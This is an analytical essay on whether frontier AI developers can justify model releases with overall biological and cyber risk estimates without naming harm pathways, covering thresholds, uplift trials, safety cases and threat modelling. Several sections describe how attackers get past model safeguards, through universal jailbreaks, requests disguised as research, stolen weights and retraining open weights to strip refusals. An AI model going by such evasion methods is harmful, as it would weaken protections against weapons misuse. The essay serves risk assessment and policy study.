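# Can an overall risk estimate justify releasing an AI model when the specific biological or cyber hazard is not named?

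## What release reports say about biological and cyber risk, and what they leave out

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, publish the risk assessment behind each release in documents called *release reports*. A system card or model card describes the tests on one model, a safeguards report covers the protections around it, and a risk report weighs models and protections together. Much of the content in these reports concerns the danger that someone might use a model to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to break into computer systems on a scale that human attackers could not manage.

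The developer writes the report and also makes the decision that the report supports. At OpenAI, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff prepare a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic issues a system card with every release and plans a wider assessment every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from February, was the first of these wider assessments under its current policy. The consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped with the biological tests and the threat analysis, but Anthropic judged the risk itself. It also concluded that its development and deployment of models "pass a societal cost-benefit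 test", using low risk as a premise.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with a published policy on severe risks. Nine of these policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, classifiers that block dangerous answers, user vetting and monitoring.

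### The terms of an assessment

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as a model's ability to help with making a known pathogen. A *threat pathway* consists of a named actor, a sequence of steps and an outcome, including the point at which the model helps. "Biological misuse" is too general to be a pathway. Even a brief description can identify one, such as a person with some university biology who gets stuck at a laboratory step, gets past it with the model's advice and releases a known agent. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, good threat modelling looks for pathways in two ways. Analysts start from a catastrophe and ask how a model might contribute to it, and they also start from what the model can do and ask how someone might misuse it.

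*Uplift* is how much better a person performs a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Anthropic measured it for Claude Opus 4 by giving people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet but not Claude, while the test group had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the test group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times, which was below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set. Every plan contained critical failures.

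How much uplift is too much remains a matter of judgement. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) observes that developers write "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift into their thresholds without defining those words. Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, while Amazon compares it with whatever is publicly available now. A moving baseline can hide a trend, since each new model may look like a small step beyond the last while the total capability available keeps growing.

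Most of the evidence comes from *proxy tasks*, harmless tasks that need skills similar to those of a dangerous one, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build the weapon. Scores on these tasks therefore do not directly measure how dangerous a model is. On one set of SecureBio questions about creatively engineering harmless biological agents, a stand-in for novel weapons, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.603, while people with doctorates scored 0.14. Anthropic still classed the result as a weak signal because it could not tell what score would correspond to real danger.

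*Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to what other models and tools already pose, while *absolute risk* is the total if every developer had similar models and practices. Marginal risk can be low even when absolute risk is high. If five companies release equally dangerous models in the same month, the fifth adds almost nothing to the existing risk, although the five together may have raised it a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual version of this "risk creep". OpenAI's policy leaves some room for risk creep by allowing the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the change, announce the adjustment and check that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

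An *aggregate risk estimate* is one verdict or number for a whole class of harm, with no breakdown by pathway. In practice, developers nearly always express it in words. They lack the records of component failures that let nuclear engineers quantify the risk of an accident, and the Forum notes that the numbers AI developers do give often come from expert opinion.

### A verdict and what stands behind it

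Anthropic's February assessment sorts catastrophic risk into four categories, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. The section on known chemical and biological weapons covers individuals or small groups with limited resources, and gives priority to biological agents that could start a pandemic. Anthropic expects such a project to take months and require dozens of questions to the model. It lists eight ways an attacker might get that much help despite the safeguards, including a publicly known jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to answer what it should refuse), abuse of a trusted customer's access, and theft of the model itself. The seventh entry reads only "[redacted]". Anthropic also removed a subsection on its protections, citing public safety.

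The section concludes that the contribution of Anthropic's models to catastrophic risk in this category is "very low but not negligible", both at the margin and in absolute terms. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), that judgement relies on the older models' weak capabilities and on safeguards for the stronger models, and Anthropic downgraded it in August.

The February text identifies the type of actor, the class of weapon and most of the routes around the safeguards. It omits the agent the weapon would use, which few people would object to. It also does not specify where the model helps most. Deloitte's specialists found substantially increased risk in "certain parts" of the path to a weapon, but the summary of their work does not identify those parts. The text gives no probability for any of the eight routes, only words such as "unlikely" and "plausible". It has no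 separate category for cyberattacks by people misusing Claude.

### Withheld, generic and unknown hazards

A hazard can be unspecified because the developer knows what it is but *withholds* it, as with the redacted seventh route. Developers usually justify this by saying that the text would be an *information hazard*, meaning true information that would help someone cause harm if published. The public then has only the developer's word for the quality of the analysis. A reviewer with clearance to read the full text could determine whether it is sound.

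A *generic* hazard is named only as a class, such as "biological misuse" or "certain parts" of the path to a weapon. This makes the claim hard to test. If a report omits the step at which the model helps, an outsider cannot work out which safeguard would interrupt the pathway or what finding would prove the verdict wrong. The outsider also cannot tell whether the broad label summarises detailed work or is as far as the work went.

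An *unknown* hazard is one that nobody has yet identified. Anthropic came close to describing this situation in its section on novel weapons, meaning ones more damaging than anything seen so far. It rated the risk low "with substantial uncertainty" and said it had not yet developed detailed threat models showing which kinds of AI help would matter most. Its tests gave only general indications. Fuller disclosure, even to a reviewer with security clearance, cannot fill this gap because there is nothing more to disclose. The remaining options are further research, monitoring after release, and a margin for error in the release decision.

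### Where the thresholds lie

Many verdicts take the form "threshold not crossed", so they depend on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. These labels came after the February text, but *CB Threat Models*, an independent summary, matches CB-1 to the wording on known weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical, for each area the company tracks.

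| Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| CB-2 (Anthropic, February 2026 wording) | Significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to do the same with weapons whose damage could far exceed that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
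| High, biological and chemical (OpenAI) | Give novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
| Critical, biological and chemical (OpenAI) | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, when connected to equipment, carry out the full production of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved |
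| High, cyber (OpenAI) | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
| Critical, cyber (OpenAI) | Find and exploit zero-days (software flaws unknown to the defenders) of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |

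Anthropic has since changed CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a third-party tracker of company policies, a model now reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold, since a model could give a team of experts significant help, and so meet the February wording, without being able to replace the team's best specialist. It is also unclear what test results would show that a model had reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it, but asked what higher number would have counted.

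OpenAI's definitions may change too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the rules was on the way. In late October, OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version, according to *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026).

The difference between High and Critical capability affects whether anyone can name the hazard. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical capability could introduce new pathways, which the framework describes as a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent". An assessor can test for Critical capability in advance but cannot list every hazard that would follow from it. For example, no one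 can list the zero-days a model will find next year without finding them first. OpenAI says novel cyber operations are so serious partly because they are unpredictable.

The Critical threshold still has some specific content. Part of its biological definition covers regulated agents, which are already known, that a model could produce without human intervention. OpenAI also tracks an area only if it can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm in that area. The framework therefore requires a pathway for the area as a whole but leaves the individual hazards unspecified.

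A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must show that its safeguards are good enough, which is a separate judgement about the risk that remains once they are in place. In February, Anthropic wrote that its stronger models "potentially do meet" the threshold for known weapons, and in the same section it rated the risk very low. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cyber. It then released GPT-6.1 Terra, also at that level, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, with the protections it had built for Astra. A rating of "very low risk" is an estimate of what is likely to happen, whereas a threshold concerns what a model can do, so the rating does not imply that the threshold has not been crossed, or vice versa.

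### Total risk and its parts

A simple identity keeps the parts of such a statement separate:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i h_i + U$$

*R* is the total risk over some period, such as a year. For each of the *n* pathways on the assessor's list, *p* is the probability that the pathway leads to harm in that period and *h* is the size of the harm if it does. *U* is the *unlisted risk*, the part of *R* from pathways the assessor did not list. The sum must count each pathway once. Marginal risk is *R* in a world with the model minus *R* in a world without it.

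To see why *U* matters, suppose an assessor lists two hypothetical pathways. One has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, and the other has a 1 in a million chance of killing a million. Each contributes one expected death a year, so together they contribute two. If *U* is 0.1, these pathways account for nearly all of the total, but if *U* is 50, even a perfect analysis of both would miss almost all of the risk.

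The three kinds of unspecified hazard appear in different parts of the identity. The developer's sum includes a term for a withheld hazard, but a reader without access cannot distinguish that term from *U*. A generic hazard combines many pathways into one term, and its single *p* and *h* may not fit any of them. Unknown hazards are part of *U* for everyone. An aggregate risk estimate is a claim about *R*, so it includes a claim about *U*, whether or not the assessor has written one down.

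People who accept all of this still disagree about what the claim can justify. Some think a well-supported estimate of the total risk is enough for release, because the decision depends on the size of the risk, not on how the harm would happen. Others would require developers to name the harm pathways before release, since nobody can check a total without seeing its parts. A third group would have developers name the pathways only to vetted reviewers, because publication would reveal some of them to attackers. The most cautious view is that credible signs of a severe hazard justify restricting a model even before anyone can identify the hazard.

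## The view that an overall risk estimate is enough

The case for relying on an overall estimate starts from the fact that a developer must either release a model or hold it back, and each option has a total expected benefit and expected harm. On this view, if two models carry the same expected harm, one through a single likely pathway and the other through fifty unlikely ones, the decision should be the same for both. Insurers already work this way. They price house fire coverage from the overall rate of fires and do not need to know which appliance will start the next one.

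AI developers have no claims history to work from, so they usually try to put a ceiling on the risk instead of measuring a rate. If every attacker has to get past the same obstacle, whatever the plan, the difficulty of that obstacle also limits the unlisted risk, *U*. A list of pathways cannot limit *U*, because its author can never be sure that it is complete.

Engineers call this kind of argument a *safety case*, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt them, in 1965. For AI models, the ceiling on risk can come from a step the model cannot help with, from a comparison with a model already released, or from safeguards that cover many pathways at once.

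### A step the model cannot help with

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an "inability argument", the argument that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. A bottleneck argument is the weaker claim that, even if the model is good at most of what an attacker needs, every pathway to harm includes at least one step where it is no use.

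Suppose an attacker gets through the bottleneck with probability *b* and through everything else with probability *r*. Even a model that made everything else certain could not raise the chance of success above *b*:

$$p_{\text{without}} = b\,r, \qquad p_{\text{with}} \le b$$

If *b* is 1 in 1,000 and *r* is 1 in 10, an attempt succeeds 1 time in 10,000 without the model and at most 1 time in 1,000 with it. At 20 attempts a year, the rate would go from one success every 500 years to at most one every 50. The attacker's chances may therefore have risen tenfold while staying low. Whether one success in 50 years is acceptable depends on how many people it would kill, which can't be determined from the bottleneck. The limit of 1 in 1,000 also applies to each attempt, so the yearly number of successes would rise if the model encouraged more people to try.

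*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out an inability argument for hacking. It came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The template begins with risk models, which are accounts of how an AI system could help an attacker. The assessor turns each one into proxy tasks, decides the conditions under which the model will attempt them, and links the results to the overall claim that the model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. Each claim appears with its argument and evidence beneath it, so a reader can see which test result supports which conclusion.

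This template mostly no longer applies to the leading models. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the company's best models found vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but failed to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets on their own. Less than two months later, OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cyber. An inability argument that is sound when written can be out of date by the next release.

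A more basic objection is that a pathway may bypass the bottleneck. Suppose 2% of attempts in the example above can take a route that avoids the difficult step, and with the model's help this route works half the time. The average chance of success is then about 1.1%, eleven times the supposed ceiling, and nearly all of it comes from the route the assessor missed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives a biological example. Experts agree that coming up with ideas is one bottleneck in developing novel threats, but a model that fails a test of ideas may still help in other ways that nobody evaluated. An attacker could also combine two models, one with good ideas and one better at carrying them out, even though each fails the test alone.

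Defenders of the bottleneck argument can correctly reply that some steps are unavoidable. An assessor does not need a list of plots to know that nobody can release a biological agent without first obtaining it. But "obtaining" covers every pathway only because the word is so abstract, and a test has to be more specific. The Frontier Model Forum points out that measuring help with building a weapon requires different evaluations from measuring help with stealing one. An assessor who asks what skills "obtaining" takes will find several bottlenecks instead of one, and will need at least a rough list of pathways. The British template makes this explicit by starting with risk models.

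Another reply is to test the whole sequence. In a threat simulation, people attempt a harmless version of a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without. The assessor does not have to guess which step is the bottleneck, because the comparison measures the effect on the final result. However, each simulation follows a particular scenario. The Forum warns that a negative result may reflect the design of the experiment or too few participants, and that the model might still be dangerous in a slightly different scenario.

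### A comparison with a model already released

An assessor can avoid most of these questions by comparing the new model with an old one. If the new model is less capable than one that was safe enough to release without special safeguards, it should be safe enough too. If it is about as capable as a model that needed safeguards, it can be released with the same safeguards.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) relies entirely on a comparison of capabilities. Code World Model (CWM) is a programming model with open weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Meta cannot place a classifier between the user and the model, watch for misuse or take the model back. It therefore compared CWM with three open models that people could already download. In the practical cyber tests, each model had ten attempts of 15 minutes each at every challenge.

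| Cyber test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, % correct | 63.6 | 69.0 | 61.4 | 70.5 |
| Public hacking challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Practice machines fully compromised, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private exploitation challenges solved, out of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Meta also found that CWM did as well as the other models or worse on biological and chemical tests, which covered laboratory knowledge and experimental design. It rated the risk "moderate" and concluded that the release would add no frontier risk beyond what already existed. Its framework describes the outcomes that concern Meta, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, but the verdict does not depend on how an attacker would cause them.

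This is good evidence for the narrow claim that CWM was no better at these tests than software attackers already had. The comparison may even understate what attackers had, since the other three models date from 2025 and the report from May 2026. Some measurement errors also matter less in a comparison. For example, Meta gave every model only basic tools, which probably understated what all of them could do, but the ranking would change only if CWM gained more than the others from better tools.

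Meta's assessment is weakest on retraining. Meta did not test what happens when someone deliberately retrains the model to remove its refusals or improve its harmful skills, and it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But with open weights, one expert can retrain the model and share the result with people without that expertise. CWM is also smaller than the largest comparison model, with 32 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) compared with 480 billion. A smaller model usually needs less hardware, so two models with equal scores may not be equally accessible.

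If it was wrong to treat gpt-oss-120b as an acceptable baseline, the verdict on CWM is wrong in the same way, even if the comparison between them is perfect. The comparison sets an upper limit on CWM's marginal risk but doesn't measure its absolute risk.

Comparing each new model with earlier ones can also lead to risk creep, a gradual rise in the risk that assessors accept. A strict rule that no new model may exceed the old ones would prevent this, but in practice assessors allow small increases. The Frontier Model Forum considers modest gains acceptable without a detailed assessment when a model seems far from any dangerous threshold. Ten increases of 10% each would leave the newest model 2.6 times as capable as the original. A careless competitor can have the same effect faster by releasing a stronger model that everyone else is then allowed to match.

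Defenders reply that a developer can only decide about its own model, and that holding back something the world already has prevents no harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further, arguing that if one developer paused to build protections while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This argument is reasonable for a developer that is behind the leaders, but much weaker for the developer with the most capable model, because there is no equal model to compare it with.

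With a fixed-date baseline, small increases in risk from one model to the next can't add up unnoticed. In its 2025 safeguards work, Anthropic measured harm against a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023, so the assessment of each later model had to include the whole increase since then. However, a fixed baseline also counts capabilities that attackers can already get elsewhere. A developer using one therefore can't argue that its model adds little risk because competitors offer the same capabilities.

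### Safeguards that cover many pathways

OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biological and cyber risk, so it could not dismiss either risk by arguing that the models lacked the capability to cause severe harm. It argued instead that severe harm "requires a chain of successful steps" and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. The models are trained to refuse unsafe requests. In the two larger models, classifiers monitor internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Other systems scan certain conversations and block unsafe output, or look for suspicious patterns across several conversations. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive capabilities for users it trusts.

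This argument is appealing because each barrier reduces the attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attack needs the model's help at five steps, and the safeguards stop the attacker at each step 80% of the time. If the barriers work independently and the attacker gets one try at each, the chance of getting through all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The assessor needs to know that there are several steps and that each involves asking the model for something it should refuse, but does not need to know what the steps are.

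This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which is doubtful. A universal jailbreak is a technique that works on most questions in an area, so an attacker who finds one may get past every layer at once. If the chance of finding one that works against all the layers is 5%, the overall chance of success is also about 5%, and the number of layers hardly matters. OpenAI evidently takes this possibility seriously, since it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a high-end AI processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and said it would keep searching after release. The results matter for estimating the risk, which depends more on the chance of a shared failure than on the strength of any one layer.

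An attacker can also avoid the barriers without breaking them by asking questions that look harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Developers can respond by blocking whole topics instead of specific requests, which protects against pathways nobody has thought of. But a broader block also stops more legitimate work, so the developer needs some idea of the pathways to decide what to block.

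### Anthropic's February argument, step by step

The chemical and biological argument in Anthropic's February 2026 assessment uses all of these methods. It concerns known weapons, and its conclusion of "very low but not negligible" depends on three main premises.

*Weaker models add little.* Anthropic sorts its models by AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, have basic protections, and Anthropic believes they would contribute little to catastrophic risk even if an attacker had full access to them. Sonnet 4 improved people's plans less than Opus 4 did in the planning trial, and it scored 0.635 on a long virology task, below Anthropic's level of concern of 0.8. But "weaker" here means weaker than Anthropic's best models. On a multiple-choice virology test where human experts scored 22.1%, the best of the weaker models scored 39.7%. The premise therefore depends on whether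 the tests where these models fall short are better guides to danger than the tests where they beat experts.

Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections to any model at least as capable as Opus 4. The main protection is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read each prompt and answer and block dangerous material. Anthropic compares the models with automated tests, and it did not repeat the human planning trial for the newer Opus 4.6. An error carried over from the earlier model's assessment does less damage here than in Meta's case, because the comparison leads to more protection.

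Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) provides part of the evidence that these classifiers work. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get past an early version and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four managed all eight, and they spent an average of 50 hours on the challenge. Anthropic later deployed smaller classifiers tuned to block fewer innocent requests, and cautioned that these changes might make them easier to beat. As of February 2026, it knew of no public universal jailbreak that had appeared since May 2025. However, its paid testers had found private ones, which took longer to fix than it had hoped.

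*A non-expert would need help for weeks or months.* This premise determines how good the classifiers have to be. Anthropic had predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. An attacker who needed continuous help with a 60-day project would then have it on 6 to 12 days at most, but one who needed only a single good session could wait for the next jailbreak.

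Anthropic based the premise on discussions with experts and did not test it directly. It wrote that it was "not in a position to have a confident view" on whether someone could draw up a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. The planning trial provides mixed evidence, since two days with the model produced much better plans but every plan still contained critical failures. If the premise is wrong, Anthropic expects the classifiers to provide some protection but is less confident in the result. Its 2025 report "provisionally excluded" brief interactions from the main analysis.

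The argument also assumes that attackers will pursue the kinds of weapon that the classifiers were designed to block. Anthropic describes its restrictions as broad, but it acknowledged in 2025 that protection was lower against approaches it had not focused on.

If all of this holds, the verdict follows without any description of how the weapon would be made. The eight routes in the February text are ways of getting help from the model, such as a jailbreak or a stolen copy, not ways of building a weapon. Putting the ceiling there is sensible because there are probably far fewer ways to get forbidden answers from Claude than to misuse them, and Anthropic can observe and test many of the routes itself. But a list of access routes can have gaps too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised the February verdict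 to "low" in August after finding one.

The argument also lacks a numerical estimate. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that confidently quantifying this risk was not feasible. One reader could take "very low" to mean one chance in a thousand, while another could take it to mean one in a million.

### A number from a survey

Surveys can produce an overall risk estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory research. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it for 13 scenarios in which large language models had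 reached a certain level of ability, and for scenarios with protective measures in place.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protective measures | 0.4% |

The survey question does not specify who causes the epidemic, with what agent or at which step the model helps, but the answers are still useful to a decision-maker. Taken at face value, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Closed model weights, safeguards against jailbreaks, and mandatory screening of customers and orders by companies that sell synthetic genetic material together lower the estimate to 0.4% in the scenario where the survey tested them. A developer that releases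 open weights cannot rely on the 0.4% figure, because it applies only if nobody releases them.

The institute's charts show a 95% confidence interval around each median. These intervals indicate how precisely the survey located the middle answer, not how widely individual experts disagreed. A median of 1.5% could come from a group that nearly all agree, or from one in which some people say 0.1% and others say 10%. The difference is important for a decision about catastrophe, since the average of the second group could be several times its median.

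The experts also underestimated the pace of progress. Most thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, on a test conducted with SecureBio. By the experts' own reasoning, the higher estimate applied almost immediately.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later exercise in which forecasters saw the results of a laboratory trial and one another's predictions. Most then slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large outbreak, and the range of answers narrowed considerably. Evidence can apparently change these estimates, although some of the agreement may have come from people adjusting to the group. The superforecasters had predicted the trial's results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts, which weakens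 the case for a developer's risk estimate that depends mainly on specialists.

The survey shows that people can state a total risk without naming a pathway and can use it to compare policies. A total is much less useful for deciding on a single release. The survey question covers every model and every attacker in the world, and the 1.5% estimate can't be divided into shares for Claude and GPT-5.6. A developer would need a separate argument, probably about bottlenecks or safeguards, to estimate how much its own model adds to the total.

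### How the wording of CB-2 changed

Aggregate verdicts also depend on wording that the developer can change. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, is an example. In February, Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to cover all uses relevant to such weapons, partly because a wider block could obstruct valuable life sciences research. Its verdict of "low" risk therefore relied on the model's inability to help with these weapons, which is always judged against some standard.

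The evidence about Opus 4.6 was mixed. Experts with doctorates used it to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus, and their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more was enough to rule out the dangerous capability. Other specialists found the model a useful "force multiplier" for the speed and breadth of research, but said it did not consistently produce new ideas. A force multiplier might well "significantly help" threat actors, which was the test in the February wording.

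Version 3.3 of the policy, dated 26 May, changed "significantly help" to "functionally substitute". Anthropic (2026) explained that the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". The footnotes describe the attackers as a team with millions of dollars and some recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes. The model would have to replace specialists of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. In one respect the new wording is stricter on Anthropic, because it covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the old wording covered only weapons that would do far more damage.

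In August, Anthropic said in its next risk assessment that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold, The Next Web reported. Under the February wording, the possibility of such uplift would have made it hard to claim that the threshold had not been crossed. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new definition covers only the replacement of scarce expertise and leaves out other ways a model could contribute. A model that helped ten ordinary teams work much faster might never meet that definition.

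Anthropic has a fair point that "significantly help" was too vague to test. The new text is more specific about who the attackers are and what they lack, but testing is still not easy. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, highlighted how much that later determination depended on labour-intensive evaluations by people.

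Someone who believes total risk is what matters can accept the criticism and keep that view. Changing a definition does not change how likely an attack is, so a sound estimate of total risk would have been the same on 25 May and 27 May. A developer can use this defence only if it publishes such an estimate separately from the threshold, in terms with a fixed meaning. Anthropic publishes a separate verdict, but "low" and "very low" have no numerical definition. A developer that changes a threshold could also report for a time whether its models meet the old wording, so that readers could see whether the model or the standard had changed.

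## The view that release needs named harm pathways

People who want developers to name harm pathways before release mainly object that outsiders can't tell whether new evidence undermines an aggregate risk estimate. Suppose a developer rates a model's biological risk as low, and a month later a trial finds that the model makes novices much better at one kind of laboratory work. The rating should change if the developer had assumed that novices fail at that work, but the trial matters much less if the developer had assumed that attackers fail at some other stage. When the release report names neither stage, nobody outside the company can tell which assumption the developer made, and the developer can keep its rating whatever the trial finds.

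Safeguards are also hard to judge without a named pathway, because each one interrupts only some pathways. A classifier can stop an attacker from getting an answer from the model, but it can't stop a step the attacker completes without the model. Customer checks work against a stranger who needs an account, but not against a trusted customer who turns hostile.

Two assessors can also write "low" about different risks, one thinking of a lone graduate and the other of a state weapons programme. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a Centre for the Governance of AI report, cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Nobody can score that forecast without deciding whether, for example, a small, botched attack with an industrial chemical counts.

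The complaint applies to cyber risk too. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed developers' published cyber thresholds and found that most were not based on specific threat models. Many relied on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and were only weakly connected to evidence about real attacks.

The comparison with insurance does not answer this objection, because insurers can estimate overall risk from past claims and AI developers have no such record. A developer has to base its estimate on someone's account of how an attack would happen. People who call for named pathways want the developer to write that account down.

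### How threat modelling works

*Threat modelling* turns a broad worry into pathways that someone can examine. The assessor picks a scenario with an outcome bad enough to affect the release decision, such as an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, and then an actor with particular skills, money and patience. The assessor divides the attack into the steps the actor must complete and marks the ones where the model could help. For each step, the assessor estimates how often the actor would succeed without the model, using a fixed set of other tools, and how often with it. Finally, the assessor estimates the number of attempts in a year and the harm if an attempt succeeds.

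The idea of dividing an attack into steps is older than the current generation of AI models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), for example, compares AI capabilities with the stages of a "biorisk chain" that Sandberg and Nelson described in 2020.

An abstract example shows what the division makes possible. Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year at an attack with four steps, and they succeed at the steps at rates of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The expected number of successes a year is:

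$$10 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

That is an average of one success a century. If a model doubles the success rate at two of the steps, the figure rises to 0.04 a year, or one success every 25 years. The table adds two variations.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
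| Model helps at steps 2 and 3 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Same, but a safeguard removes the help at step 3 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Model helps at steps 2 and 3 and encourages more people to try | 20 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

With the steps written out, an assessor can see that a safeguard at step 3 halves the risk, while blocking the model's answers about step 1 would not reduce it because the model gives no useful help there. A trial that found no uplift at step 2 would also halve the estimate. Multiplying the estimate by the harm per success gives the pathway's expected deaths or costs, which form one term in the sum for total risk.

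The multiplication assumes independence, meaning that passing one step does not change an attacker's chance of passing the next. This is often false because attackers differ in skill. Suppose one attempt in ten comes from a skilled group that always passes steps 3 and 4, while everyone else always fails both. The success rate at each of those steps is still 0.1 across all attempts, but the chance of passing both is 0.1 instead of 0.01 because the same attackers pass both. If skill makes no difference at the first two steps, the expected number of successes without the model is 0.1 a year, ten times the original answer, even though all four rates were correct.

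The error can also go the other way, for example if attackers who rush one step leave traces that get them caught at the next. An assessor can avoid both errors by estimating each rate only for attackers who have passed the earlier steps, but evidence about them is scarce because so few get that far.

### From a laboratory trial to a yearly risk

Righetti applied this method to one biological pathway, an epidemic that an individual or a group of up to five people causes deliberately with a virus they have made. His aim was to work out what a capability test implies about the risk to society. The model multiplies six quantities:

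$$\text{expected deaths a year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

*A* is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money, and *L* is the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory. *O* is the share of those who would also get past obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police. *R* is the share who would try in a given year. *E* is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimated most of these separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, and everyone else.

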